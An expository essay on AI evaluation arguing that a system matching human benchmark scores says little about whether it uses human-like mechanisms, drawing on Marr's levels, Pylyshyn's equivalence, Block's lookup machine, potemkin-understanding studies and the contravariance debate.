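# Why matching human outcomes tells us little about matching human mechanisms in AI evaluation

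## Outcomes, processes and mechanisms

AI evaluation measures what artificial intelligence systems can do and how they behave. Much of it uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and researchers often compare a system's score with that of a group of people. Very different procedures can produce the same answers, so matching scores only weakly support the inference, which readers easily make, that the system does the task the way people do and will keep behaving as people would when the tasks change.

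A school test shows why matching outcomes tell us little about matching mechanisms. Anna and Ben take a test of twenty multiplication questions, all from the tables up to 12 × 12, and both answer every question correctly. Anna calculates 7 × 12 by adding 7 × 10 and 7 × 2. Ben has memorised the tables and recites the sevens until he reaches the twelfth line. Two hundred more questions from the tables would not reveal this difference. Then the teacher asks for 13 × 14. Anna adds 13 × 10 and 13 × 4 and writes 182. Ben has not memorised the answer, so he has to guess unless he can also calculate.

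The mark is an outcome measure, a score that depends only on final results. The most common outcome measure in AI research is accuracy. Others include agreement with a human rater, a change in a reader's attitude and the number of games won. A process measure is any measurement of how a result came about, such as the errors a system makes, the rule it states, the steps it takes or the activity inside it. The mechanism is the set of representations and steps inside the system that produce the output. Process measures are evidence about the mechanism, but they can mislead. If Ben copied Anna's working underneath his recited answers, a teacher who marked the working would credit him with a method he never used.

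### Human-level, and which humans

"Human-level" means only that a system equals a stated human comparison group on a stated outcome measure. Whether a system is human-level can depend on how the test is presented. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for ConceptARC, a benchmark of 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People recruited through the online platform Prolific solved 73% at the first attempt. The study also tested OpenAI's o3, a language model (a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next). It is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. At medium effort and without extra software, o3 solved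 77.1% of the puzzles when the grids were given as tables of numbers, but only 5.6% when they were given as images, which is how people had seen them. With the same puzzles, human group and metric, o3 was therefore above human-level with tables and far below it with images.

The human score also depends on how it is measured. On the original ARC puzzles, on which ConceptARC is based, average human accuracy was 64% on the public evaluation set, and the ARC Prize competition counts a puzzle as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, complains that critics examine machine performance closely but give very little scrutiny to how a study selects and scores its human participants. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise designing human tests around known differences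 between people and algorithms, such as an algorithm's ability to repeat a task indefinitely without tiring. They also note that papers claiming a machine has outperformed people may not even report how many people took part or how expert they were.

Comparisons between people and models sometimes test them under different conditions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study that found people better than language models at grammatical agreement across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher, Lampinen, gave the models a few examples in their prompts, the models did as well as the people or better. The choice of tasks also matters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an analysis of definitions of artificial general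 intelligence, points out that a result is no more general than the tasks used to produce it, and that whoever makes the claim chooses those tasks.

### Marr's levels and Pylyshyn's two kinds of equivalence

Cognitive scientists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they too had to infer hidden procedures from behaviour. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed describing any information-processing system at three levels, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to AI. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the implementation level is the physical material that carries them out. The name "computational" is somewhat misleading, because that level covers the mapping from inputs to outputs but not how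 the system computes it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the example of a single sorting procedure that could run as Python code on a laptop, as C++ on another computer, or as a person sorting index cards by hand.

Chloe, a third pupil, multiplies by halving and doubling. For 13 × 14, she halves 13 repeatedly, dropping remainders (13, 6, 3, 1), doubles 14 the same number of times (14, 28, 56, 112), and adds the numbers in the second list that are paired with odd numbers in the first: 14 + 56 + 112 = 182. Anna and Chloe agree at the computational level for every pair of whole numbers but differ at the algorithmic level. Ben differs from both even at the computational level, because he has stored products only up to 12 × 12. The test didn't reveal this difference because it included no questions beyond that range.

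Something similar happens when a system is tested on a different problem from the one it was trained on. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, was trained to predict text. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29, even though counting 29 letters is no harder. Ku and colleagues suggest that this is probably because the number 30 appears more often in ordinary writing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer reasoning models do much better on such tasks, although their accuracy still varies with how probable the answer is as text.

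The philosopher and psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn turned the distinction into a standard for comparing two systems. They are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, as Anna and Chloe do. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same basic operations, which he called the functional architecture. The architecture belongs in the definition because, as Pylyshyn (1984) argues in *Computation and Cognition*, nobody can describe an algorithm without assuming something about the machine that runs it, since the machine must be able to perform each elementary step directly. For Anna, "7 × 10" may be one step, but a pupil who has to add seven ten times needs several.

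Equal scores don't establish even weak equivalence. Two pupils who each get eighteen out of twenty questions right may have missed different ones, and two who give identical answers may answer differently on a question outside the test. A machine that looked up stored answers could match a person on any finite list of questions. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* (Dawson, 2022) gives the classic example of ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a therapist's conversation. ELIZA fitted the user's sentences into templates and returned them as replies without attempting to model understanding, yet Weizenbaum found some people very hard to convince that it was not human.

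### Evidence about the process

Response time is one source of evidence for strong equivalence. Anna answers 7 × 10 quickly, while Ben must first go through nine lines of the table. Dawson describes an experiment based on the same principle, in which Saul Sternberg had people memorize a short list and then say, as quickly as possible, whether a given item was on it. If they searched the list in order and stopped at a match, they would on average check only half the list before a "yes", so each extra item on the list should slow "yes" answers half as much as "no" answers. If they always searched to the end, each extra item should slow both equally. Sternberg's results fitted the full search. Both procedures always give the right answer, so accuracy could not have distinguished them.

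Errors are another source of evidence about process. Pylyshyn cites with approval work on children's subtraction, which found that seemingly random, silly mistakes came from detailed, orderly rules the children were following. He is more cautious about asking people to think aloud, because they skip steps and may rationalize after the fact.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that processing times and verbal reports cannot decide between rival computational models unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state, and that psychologists therefore cannot determine which procedure people use without studying the brain. This objection is serious for human psychology but less damaging for AI, at least when researchers have access to a model's internals and can look for the states directly.

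Researchers have two main tools for studying a model's mechanisms. A probe is a simple predictor trained to read information from the model's internal activity. A causal intervention changes that activity and checks whether the output changes as predicted. van Duijn and colleagues illustrate both with a story in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is out. A model may correctly answer that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard because it tracks his belief, or because its training data included the story. A probe can test whether the model's activity encodes where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it actually is. That alone would not show that the model uses the information. If researchers then change the encoded belief to green and the model answers "green", the encoded belief probably helped produce the answer. Such evidence is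 scarce so far, and most of it comes from small models and narrow tasks.

An evaluator without access to a model's internals can still read its reasoning trace, the text the model writes before its answer. The trace's value depends on its faithfulness, meaning how far it reflects what produced the answer. For agents, which are systems that act, observe the effects and adjust what they do next, the evaluator can also read a log of actions.

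Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, want a standard of comparison built on activity of this kind. They rename Pylyshyn's strong equivalence "hard equivalence" and set it aside for AI as neither attainable nor desirable, since a language model is unlikely to run a brain's algorithm and has no need to. "Strong equivalence" in their usage means a match on seven features of a process:

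- trying and revising many attempts
- returning to the same material over time
- tolerating uncertainty instead of settling early on an answer
- responding to resistance from the material
- judging which problems are worth working on
- answering to other people
- being changed by the work

By this standard, they rate Centaur, a language model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower body of data) to predict human choices in psychology experiments, as at most weakly equivalent to human cognition. The features are attractive because they can be observed in both people and machines. But two systems could both try, fail and revise through quite different internal computations, so a perfect match on all seven features would not show whether the systems share a mechanism. Outside that paper, "strong equivalence" keeps Pylyshyn's meaning.

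### Performance and competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between performance, which is what a system scores or does on a particular occasion, and competence, which is the general ability that the test should reveal. Psychologists call the ability a test is meant to measure its construct. Millière and Rathkopf use the example of two students to show that good performance can occur without competence, and competence without good performance. One student lacks the knowledge but passes by cheating, while the other has the knowledge but fails from nerves. A system resembles the student who cheats if it scores well through a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test through features unrelated to the construct, even if nobody intended to deceive.

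Infant researchers have long dealt with failures that may hide knowledge. Babies drop toys as if they had no idea that things fall, yet in puppet displays they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes this as a sign that the infants knew about falling and that poor motor control had hidden it. He asks for the same care with machines, which may fail because of how they receive a picture or which answers the test allows. In the ConceptARC study, Beger and colleagues concluded that accuracy overestimated the models' grasp of the intended concepts when the puzzles came as text and underestimated it when they came as images.

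Ben's way and Anna's can coexist in one system. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Nanda and colleagues on a small neural network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The network had formed a general procedure for the task, but answers it had memorized earlier kept interfering, and it did poorly on new sums until further training removed those answers. For a while, the test score understated what the network had learned. Millière and Rathkopf would not count a giant table of memorized sums as competence at addition. They would count a general algorithm, even one unlike ours, and by the same standard Chloe can multiply.

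### What an evaluator wants from a score

Evaluators usually give a test to predict performance on new cases, and the mechanism matters when those cases differ from the ones tested. Ben's score of twenty out of twenty is an excellent predictor of his result on next week's test of the same tables, but a poor predictor of whether he can work out 13 × 14. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites a definition of capability by Harding and Sharadin that also covers untested cases. On this definition, a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and the success must not be a coincidence.

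The evaluator also wants to estimate risk, which depends on the kind of failures and the harm they do, as well as their number. Faced with 13 × 14, Ben might leave a blank or confidently write 168, the answer to 12 × 14. A teacher marking homework can treat these failures alike, but a pharmacist working out a dose can't, because a confident wrong answer could lead to a patient getting the wrong dose.

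The evaluator also wants a basis for deciding how closely to watch a system and what to watch for. If Anna makes a mistake, her working shows it, and the teacher can correct the line where it occurred. If Ben gives only an answer, the teacher has to do the sum again to check it. If he copied his working from Anna, it is worse than no working, because it misleads the teacher about how he reached his answer.

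## What an equal score is evidence for

The teacher has two perfect test papers in front of her. She knows that Anna multiplies by splitting numbers into tens and units, and she concludes that Ben must do the same. People often reason about AI systems in this way:

1. The system scores as well as people do on a test.
2. People get that score because they use a certain mechanism, M.
3. Therefore the system uses M.

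Steps 1 and 2 can both be true while step 3 is false. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, for example, but aeroplanes don't flap their wings. The argument also needs the premise that hardly anything except M would produce that score, but people rarely state it.

Evaluators often then infer that the system can do other things that people who use M can do. For example, they may infer that a system that answers exam questions about treatment can also treat patients. This conclusion is also unsupported without the missing premise.

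In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring human-like computation from human-level behaviour. They accept that Centaur, their main example, predicts human choices well, but object that many different internal organisations could produce the same outputs from the same inputs. This problem is related to what machine-learning researchers call underspecification.

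### The lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case. He was criticizing the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Because judges can be gullible, Block first improved the test by counting a machine as intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that would meet this standard without being intelligent.

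In Block's thought experiment, a large team of programmers lists every conversation that someone could type within an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite. To keep the replies in character, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and it can continue this way for the whole hour. Every reply makes sense, but Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything clever that it types.

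Block also describes a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Someone who saw only the moves would think Jones was brilliant.

Block thinks a system can be intelligent without working like a person. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and behave just as we do. Psychologists then discover that the Martians' minds work by very different mechanisms. Block says that denying their intelligence for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". His objection to the lookup machine is to the particular way it works, and a system that works in some other unfamiliar way might still be intelligent. Evaluators therefore have to ask separately whether a system has an ability and whether it uses the human mechanism for it.

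One objection is that nobody could build the lookup machine. Block himself roughly estimated its size: if there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence. He also suggested ways to shrink it. Conversations with the same opening could share storage, the test could use a simplified English of 850 words, or a smaller store could be combined with tricks like those of ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist.

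In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber calculated the longest Turing Test that a machine could pass by only looking up memorized replies. The number of possible conversations multiplies with every sentence, but physics limits how much information a region of space can hold and how fast signals can cross it. According to his blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), these limits mean that such a machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds. If this is right, a judge can rule out pure lookup after an hour of unrestricted conversation. Shieber concludes that the Turing Test can itself reveal the extra conditions for intelligence that critics say it leaves out.

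This reply works for long, open-ended conversations, but most AI tests are very different. The answer key to 10,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each takes up about 2,500 bytes, roughly a page of text. Ben needs only 144 products to get full marks on any test of the tables up to 12 × 12. A system could also store only some of the answers, use shortcuts for others and guess the rest, and its total might still equal the human average. Ruling out lookup doesn't show that the system has a human mechanism either, since Chloe's halving and doubling also works on questions whose answers nobody could have stored.

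### How much a match should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much depends on the missing premise. Suppose that before the test an evaluator gives a probability of 0.2 to the system having a human-like mechanism, and that a system with such a mechanism would match the human score with probability 0.9. The evaluator still needs the false-match rate, which is the probability that a system with some other mechanism would also match the score.

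The probability of a human-like mechanism after a match is:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × false-match rate)

If the false-match rate is 0.7, the probability of a human-like mechanism given the match is 0.18 ÷ 0.74, or about 0.24, barely above the evaluator's initial 0.2. If the false-match rate is 0.05, the probability is 0.18 ÷ 0.22, or about 0.82. These numbers are illustrative, but the score and the human average it equals are the same in both cases. The match makes a human-like mechanism more likely than not only if the false-match rate is below 0.225.

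The starting probability matters too. Richardson and colleagues think a language model is unlikely to run a brain's algorithm, and someone who agrees might start at 0.02 instead of 0.2. Even with a false-match rate of 0.05, a match would raise the probability only to about 0.27.

Training a system towards a test raises the false-match rate. Developers adjust a model to improve its score and drop the versions that do badly, which favours any mechanism that scores well, whether or not it resembles a human one. After enough selection, nearly every remaining system will match the human score, so a match no longer helps to distinguish humanlike mechanisms from others. Centaur's developers fine-tuned it on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 experiments. Da Pelo and colleagues find it unsurprising that the model's choices resemble people's, because its training rewarded agreement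 with people.

A model that saw the test questions during training can reach an equal score even more easily, because it may be able to repeat the answers regardless of how it would do on new questions. Exam questions are especially likely to cause this problem because teachers and publishers post old papers and worked solutions online for students.

An examiner can lower the false-match rate by writing new questions, keeping them secret, and choosing ones that different mechanisms would answer differently, such as 13 × 14 for Anna and Ben. Some researchers argue that hard tasks lower the rate even without these precautions, because few mechanisms can do them.

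But new questions won't reduce every kind of false match equally. Suppose the evaluator divides the 0.8 probability of a non-human mechanism into 0.5 for recall of stored answers and 0.3 for a general method unlike ours. On new questions, recall matches the human score with probability 0.01, while either general method, human or non-human, matches it with probability 0.9. After a match, the probability that the system has some general method is 0.45 ÷ 0.455, or about 0.99, but the probability that it has the human one is only 0.18 ÷ 0.455, or about 0.40. The evaluator can therefore be almost certain that the system can do the task and still think it probably uses a non-human method.

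### Why exams work for people

Teachers can learn a good deal about their students from a well-made exam without calculating false-match rates. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways, and do so consistently. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore reveal all the usual misunderstandings.

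The formal version starts with X, the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels every text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). Only one interpretation, f\*, is correct. F<sub>h</sub> is the set of all interpretations a human might have, and F<sub>l</sub> is the set of all those a language model might have.

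A keystone set S is a smallest set of texts such that any human interpretation that agrees with f\* on all of S must be f\*. Anyone who has misunderstood the concept will therefore answer at least one question in S incorrectly, so the false-match rate for such people in the earlier calculation is zero.

Suppose people hold only four views about haiku. Some know the correct rule, some believe in 5-8-5, some think any three-line poem will do, and some think only poems in Japanese count. The table shows how these people would judge three English poems, and how a model would judge them if it counted syllables correctly in poems about nature but accepted any three lines on other subjects.

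| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem about frost | 5-8-5 poem about frost | 5-8-5 poem about a bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | valid | invalid | invalid |
| 5-8-5 | invalid | valid | valid |
| Any three lines | valid | valid | valid |
| Only in Japanese | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| The model's rule | valid | invalid | valid |

The two frost poems form a keystone set. Either poem alone would fail to rule out one misunderstanding, but among the four human views, only the correct rule gives the right answer for both. A teacher can therefore safely stop after two questions. The model also classifies both poems correctly, but then wrongly accepts the bus poem.

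Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f\* on a whole keystone set but differs from f\* somewhere else. Each text the model misinterprets is a potemkin. Their main theoretical result is that keystone sets are valid tests for models if F<sub>l</sub> = F<sub>h</sub>, that is, if models can have exactly the same interpretations as people.

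This condition is stronger than necessary. It would be enough if every interpretation a model might have were one that some person might have, even if people had others as well. But nobody has listed the interpretations that people or models might have of any real concept. Exam writers learn about human misunderstandings from years of marking students' work, and they have no such experience with a new model.

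An interpretation covers only which texts a system accepts, not how it decides, so Anna and Chloe have the same interpretation of multiplication however each of them reaches an answer. Even a perfectly valid keystone set therefore gives no evidence about mechanism in the sense used here. It can support inferring from a few right answers that a system will get many others right, but not that it processes them as humans do.

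### Models that define a concept and then misuse it

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When Mancoridis and colleagues asked it to fill a gap in a four-line poem where the missing word had to rhyme with "out", it chose "soft", then seemed to recognise that the two words don't rhyme. The researchers think no human would give this combination of answers.

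To find out how common such cases are, they chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models wrote a total of 224 definitions, and the researchers marked 94.2% as correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could use the concept by asking it to say whether an example was an instance, write a new instance that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

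The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classification figure needs care, because the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers so that pure guessing would score 1. The models actually got about 28% of these questions wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong. The other two figures are not doubled, so the models failed 40% of the time. (The conference version of the paper by Mancoridis and colleagues prints 0.44 as the overall classification rate, but the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.)

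The researchers describe potemkins as ubiquitous, but their results vary widely. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to construct an example in game theory, while Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when writing or editing examples of psychological biases. Each model's generation rate in a given field is based on at most a dozen responses, so these extremes may partly be luck.

### Would people do better?

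Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to a human comparison group. They selected examples of model errors that, in their judgement, a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. A human baseline matters more here than in most studies, because a keystone is by definition something that only a person who interprets the concept correctly gets right. If many people can recite a concept's definition and then misuse it, the definition is not a keystone, and the models' failures, though real, are not potemkins.

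A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, makes this objection. Students do memorise definitions to pass exams, and many people can use an idea they couldn't define. The critic has no data on people either, and guesses that they would fail less often than the models. The critic also accuses the researchers of inflating their numbers by doubling them, and halves all the rates to correct for this. Halving is right for classification but wrong for generating and editing, where it turns a real failure rate of 40% into 20%.

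Some of the tasks look hard enough that people who understand the concept could still fail them. One prompt asked for a game with a three-by-three table of payoffs and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. A student could know what that means and still make a mistake filling in the table. For the task of classifying psychological biases, the researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and used the majority view of three psychologists as the right answer. On a borderline post, a model that disagreed with the majority might have agreed with one of the psychologists.

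Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that a definition is too weak a test. In the conference version, they say they would trust someone who could define a haiku and also provide a few examples. They simulated a stricter keystone by requiring a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, then checked its answers to ten more questions. Performance improved only modestly. This counts against the idea that the models had only memorised definitions and that a few practical questions would have revealed this, but it doesn't show how people would have done.

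Another of their experiments relies less on a comparison with people. They asked nine models to produce true and false examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether its own examples were genuine. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time overall, with rates of about 32% for GPT-4o and below 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. The researchers take this as a sign of conflicting representations of the same concept. Such contradictions also fit poorly with their framework, which gives each system one fixed function f. A model that classifies the same text differently from one query to the next may have no settled rule about haiku, or it may have the right rule and apply it unreliably. In either case, it isn't following a consistent but alien rule.

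They also tried to measure potemkins automatically, using questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write related questions, answer them and then grade its answers. It also graded versions of those answers in which it had deliberately put a subtle mistake. About 31% of the grades (0.62 after doubling) didn't match whether the model had been trying to write a correct or an incorrect answer. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if a grandfather of one's father and a grandfather of the other's mother were brothers, but then marked this answer wrong.

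Mancoridis and colleagues call this result a lower bound on the rate of potemkins, since the measured rate falls when the grader misses a mistake. But the method counts every slip as a misunderstanding. People who know what a third cousin is can also lose track of generations, which doesn't mean they lack the concept.

### Evidence from newer models

The models in the study were all released by early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on 2026 models. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a related benchmark that tests how models behave in strategic situations, reports that leading models identify the type of game very accurately. Models that did this well also tended to be good at finding Nash equilibria, the combinations of choices from which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. The classification failures in game theory may therefore be largely out of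 date. But constructing a game to order is a different task, and several of the older models did worst on it.

The gap between explaining and doing could have a deeper cause than the weakness of particular models. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that language models learn to explain a procedure and to carry it out as two separate kinds of pattern completion, with nothing that automatically connects them. People who can explain a procedure can usually carry it out, which is why teachers trust a good explanation. A model can produce one because it has read vast numbers of explanations, even if it can't carry out the procedure. If this account is right, a correct definition should be poor evidence that a language model can apply the concept, and the gap should appear wherever researchers look for it.

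*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) partly tests that prediction. It compares how well models recognise what a character in a story knows or believes with how well they use this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On a benchmark called SimpleToM, the gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. A Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. If recognising mental states gave this model the ability to reason with them, it should have done much better on the applied questions.

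On another benchmark, OpenToM, the gap was never more than 8.5 points, and on a third, DynToM, a Qwen model did 7.3 points better at reasoning about how mental states change than at recognising them. Changing how the models were tested also recovered part of the lost accuracy, so some of the failures happened despite an ability the models had. These results are hard to reconcile with a complete split between explaining and doing. They also mean that a question that works as a keystone for people may work for one model but not another, or on one test of an ability but not another, so the evaluator has to check by giving the model the applied questions as well.

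## Whether hard tasks force different systems into the same mechanism

The argument so far is that a human-level score is weak evidence of a human mechanism because many other mechanisms could produce it. The strongest objection is that very few mechanisms can do hard tasks. Ben's memorised tables won't be enough if the teacher may ask for any product of two whole numbers. If she also wants each answer within a few seconds, a pupil who finds 13 × 14 by adding 14 thirteen times will fail too. Each new demand leaves fewer methods that work. A system that has to multiply, recognise faces in poor light, follow a contract and explain a joke must meet a huge number of demands, so any two systems that can do it all may well work in much the same way. Human brains can do it all, so an AI system that does as well should work like them.

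Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins called this the contravariance principle in 2024, because the set of solutions shrinks as the constraints on it grow. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) adds that the comparison assumes networks of a fixed size. If the principle holds for the tasks evaluators use, it supplies the missing premise for inferring equal mechanisms from equal scores.

"The same mechanism" can mean that two systems have similar representations, so that they treat the same things as alike, or that they use the same algorithm, so that they follow the same steps. People also often take it to mean that the systems will fail on the same cases. Two systems can match in one of these ways but not in another. Anna and Chloe both write numbers in decimal digits but multiply them by different methods. Two pupils who both use Anna's method may still get different questions wrong, because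 one makes mistakes in the seven times table and the other in the eight times table.

### Artificial networks and the visual system

The best evidence for convergence comes from vision. Researchers train a neural network to recognise objects, then show the same pictures to the network and to an animal or person whose brain activity they record. For each recorded neuron, they look for a weighted sum of the network's units that predicts the neuron's response. In Yamins and Nayebi's review of fifteen years of such work, networks that are better at the task usually predict the brain better, and their early, middle and late layers tend to match early, middle and late visual areas. Networks trained only to name objects also develop units that respond to edges at particular angles, as many neurons in the first visual area of the cortex do.

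However, prediction can succeed for the wrong reasons. *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they match the brain's object recognition. When researchers manipulated the images, they found that most of the predictive success came from the backgrounds rather than the objects.

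Yamins and Nayebi have proved a version of the contravariance principle. Two networks match loosely at a layer if a linear formula converts one network's activity there into the other's. They match tightly if each unit has its own counterpart that responds in the same way, apart from scale. Suppose a layer has *d* units and the task can't be solved unless the next layer uses the output of at least *m* of them. If two networks that solve the task match loosely at this layer and the next, then at least *m*/*d* of this layer's units must match tightly. For example, if the task needs at least 800 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 80% of the layer's units must have such counterparts.

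The proof relies on a step that networks apply to each unit separately, such as replacing negative values with zero. If two layers distributed the same information differently across their units, this step would change them in different ways, and no linear formula could convert one into the other. A second theorem shows that in networks with no redundant units, a loose match at the final layer forces tight matches in the earlier layers, apart from a vanishingly small set of exceptions.

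Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They leave open whether real brains and networks are minimal in this sense, and whether training tends to produce the exceptional cases. They also suggest that good performance alone eventually forces the tight match, but their theorem assumes that the final layer's activity already matches on every input, which is a much stronger condition than an equal benchmark score.

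Huang and colleagues came closer to showing a shared algorithm. They trained networks from different random starting points and found that on harder tasks the networks' activity unfolded in more similar ways, even though their connection strengths differed more. This supports contravariance, the idea that harder tasks push systems toward similar solutions, among networks of the same kind trained on the same task. It doesn't show whether a brain would find the same solution.

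### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that convergence extends to networks trained on quite different data. It argues that pictures and sentences both reflect the same world, so a network that models either kind well enough should end up with a similar statistical model of that world. Besides contravariance, the paper gives two reasons to expect this: larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best solution, and training favours simple solutions.

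"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those able to do more tasks had more similar representations. It then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, it listed the other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, listed the pictures whose captions the language model represented most similarly, and measured the share of pictures on both lists. Better language models overlapped more with the vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1.

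Huh and colleagues didn't know whether to call a score of 0.16 strong or weak. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and lists of ten neighbours. With those numbers, unrelated models would share about 0.01 of their neighbours by chance (10 ÷ 1,023). A score of 0.16 is about sixteen times the chance level for a single comparison, but the models still share fewer than two neighbours in ten.

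Gröger and colleagues also found two flaws in the usual measurements. Many similarity scores rise with the number of units in a layer, even when two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deep networks because they have more pairs. To correct for both flaws, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures, repeated the whole procedure to see what scores chance would produce, and counted only the similarity above that level.

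Much of the convergence then disappeared. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares the arrangement of all the items, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. Better language models therefore match vision models more closely in which items are most alike, but there is little evidence that they do so in how far apart items are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports a link between performance and similarity only on the nearest-neighbour measure.

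Philosophers have objected to the conclusion about reality. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), correlations can't settle what an internal state represents. A state that activates for pictures of dogs might represent dogs or anything with fur and four legs. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models have aligned representations but rejects the Platonic explanation.

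Huh and colleagues set limits on their claim that matter more to an evaluator. They expect convergence only in systems trained to do many tasks well, and say a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts. Today's language models are general, but they may still use a shortcut for a particular kind of question, and a benchmark often tests only one kind. Huh and colleagues also note that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, so some of the resemblance to people may come from that imitation and not from the difficulty of the tasks.

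### Is language one hard task?

Language is a test case for contravariance because language models now use it so well. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defend the study of these models against commentators, mostly linguists and cognitive scientists. One commentator, Resnik, imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything people have ever written. He asks why anyone would expect the contents of the aliens' heads to correspond to ours.

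Resnik doubts that contravariance applies, because language, unlike object recognition, breaks down into very distinct subproblems. If he is right, there could be many solutions even though the whole task is hard. For example, with five independent subproblems and three workable solutions to each, there would be 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 ways to do the whole task. Futrell and Mahowald reply that psycholinguists have overemphasised this division, and that much evidence suggests people process sound, grammar and meaning together. In that case, a solution to one part has to fit all the others, and most of the 243 combinations would fail.

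Futrell and Mahowald also point to studies that used probes and causal interventions to find hierarchical sentence structure, of the kind linguists describe, inside language models. This is better evidence than fluent output because it concerns the model's internals. But they say that the models' analyses of sentences can be wrong and don't always generalise as people's would. They also concede that convergence may be possible in theory but not happen in practice.

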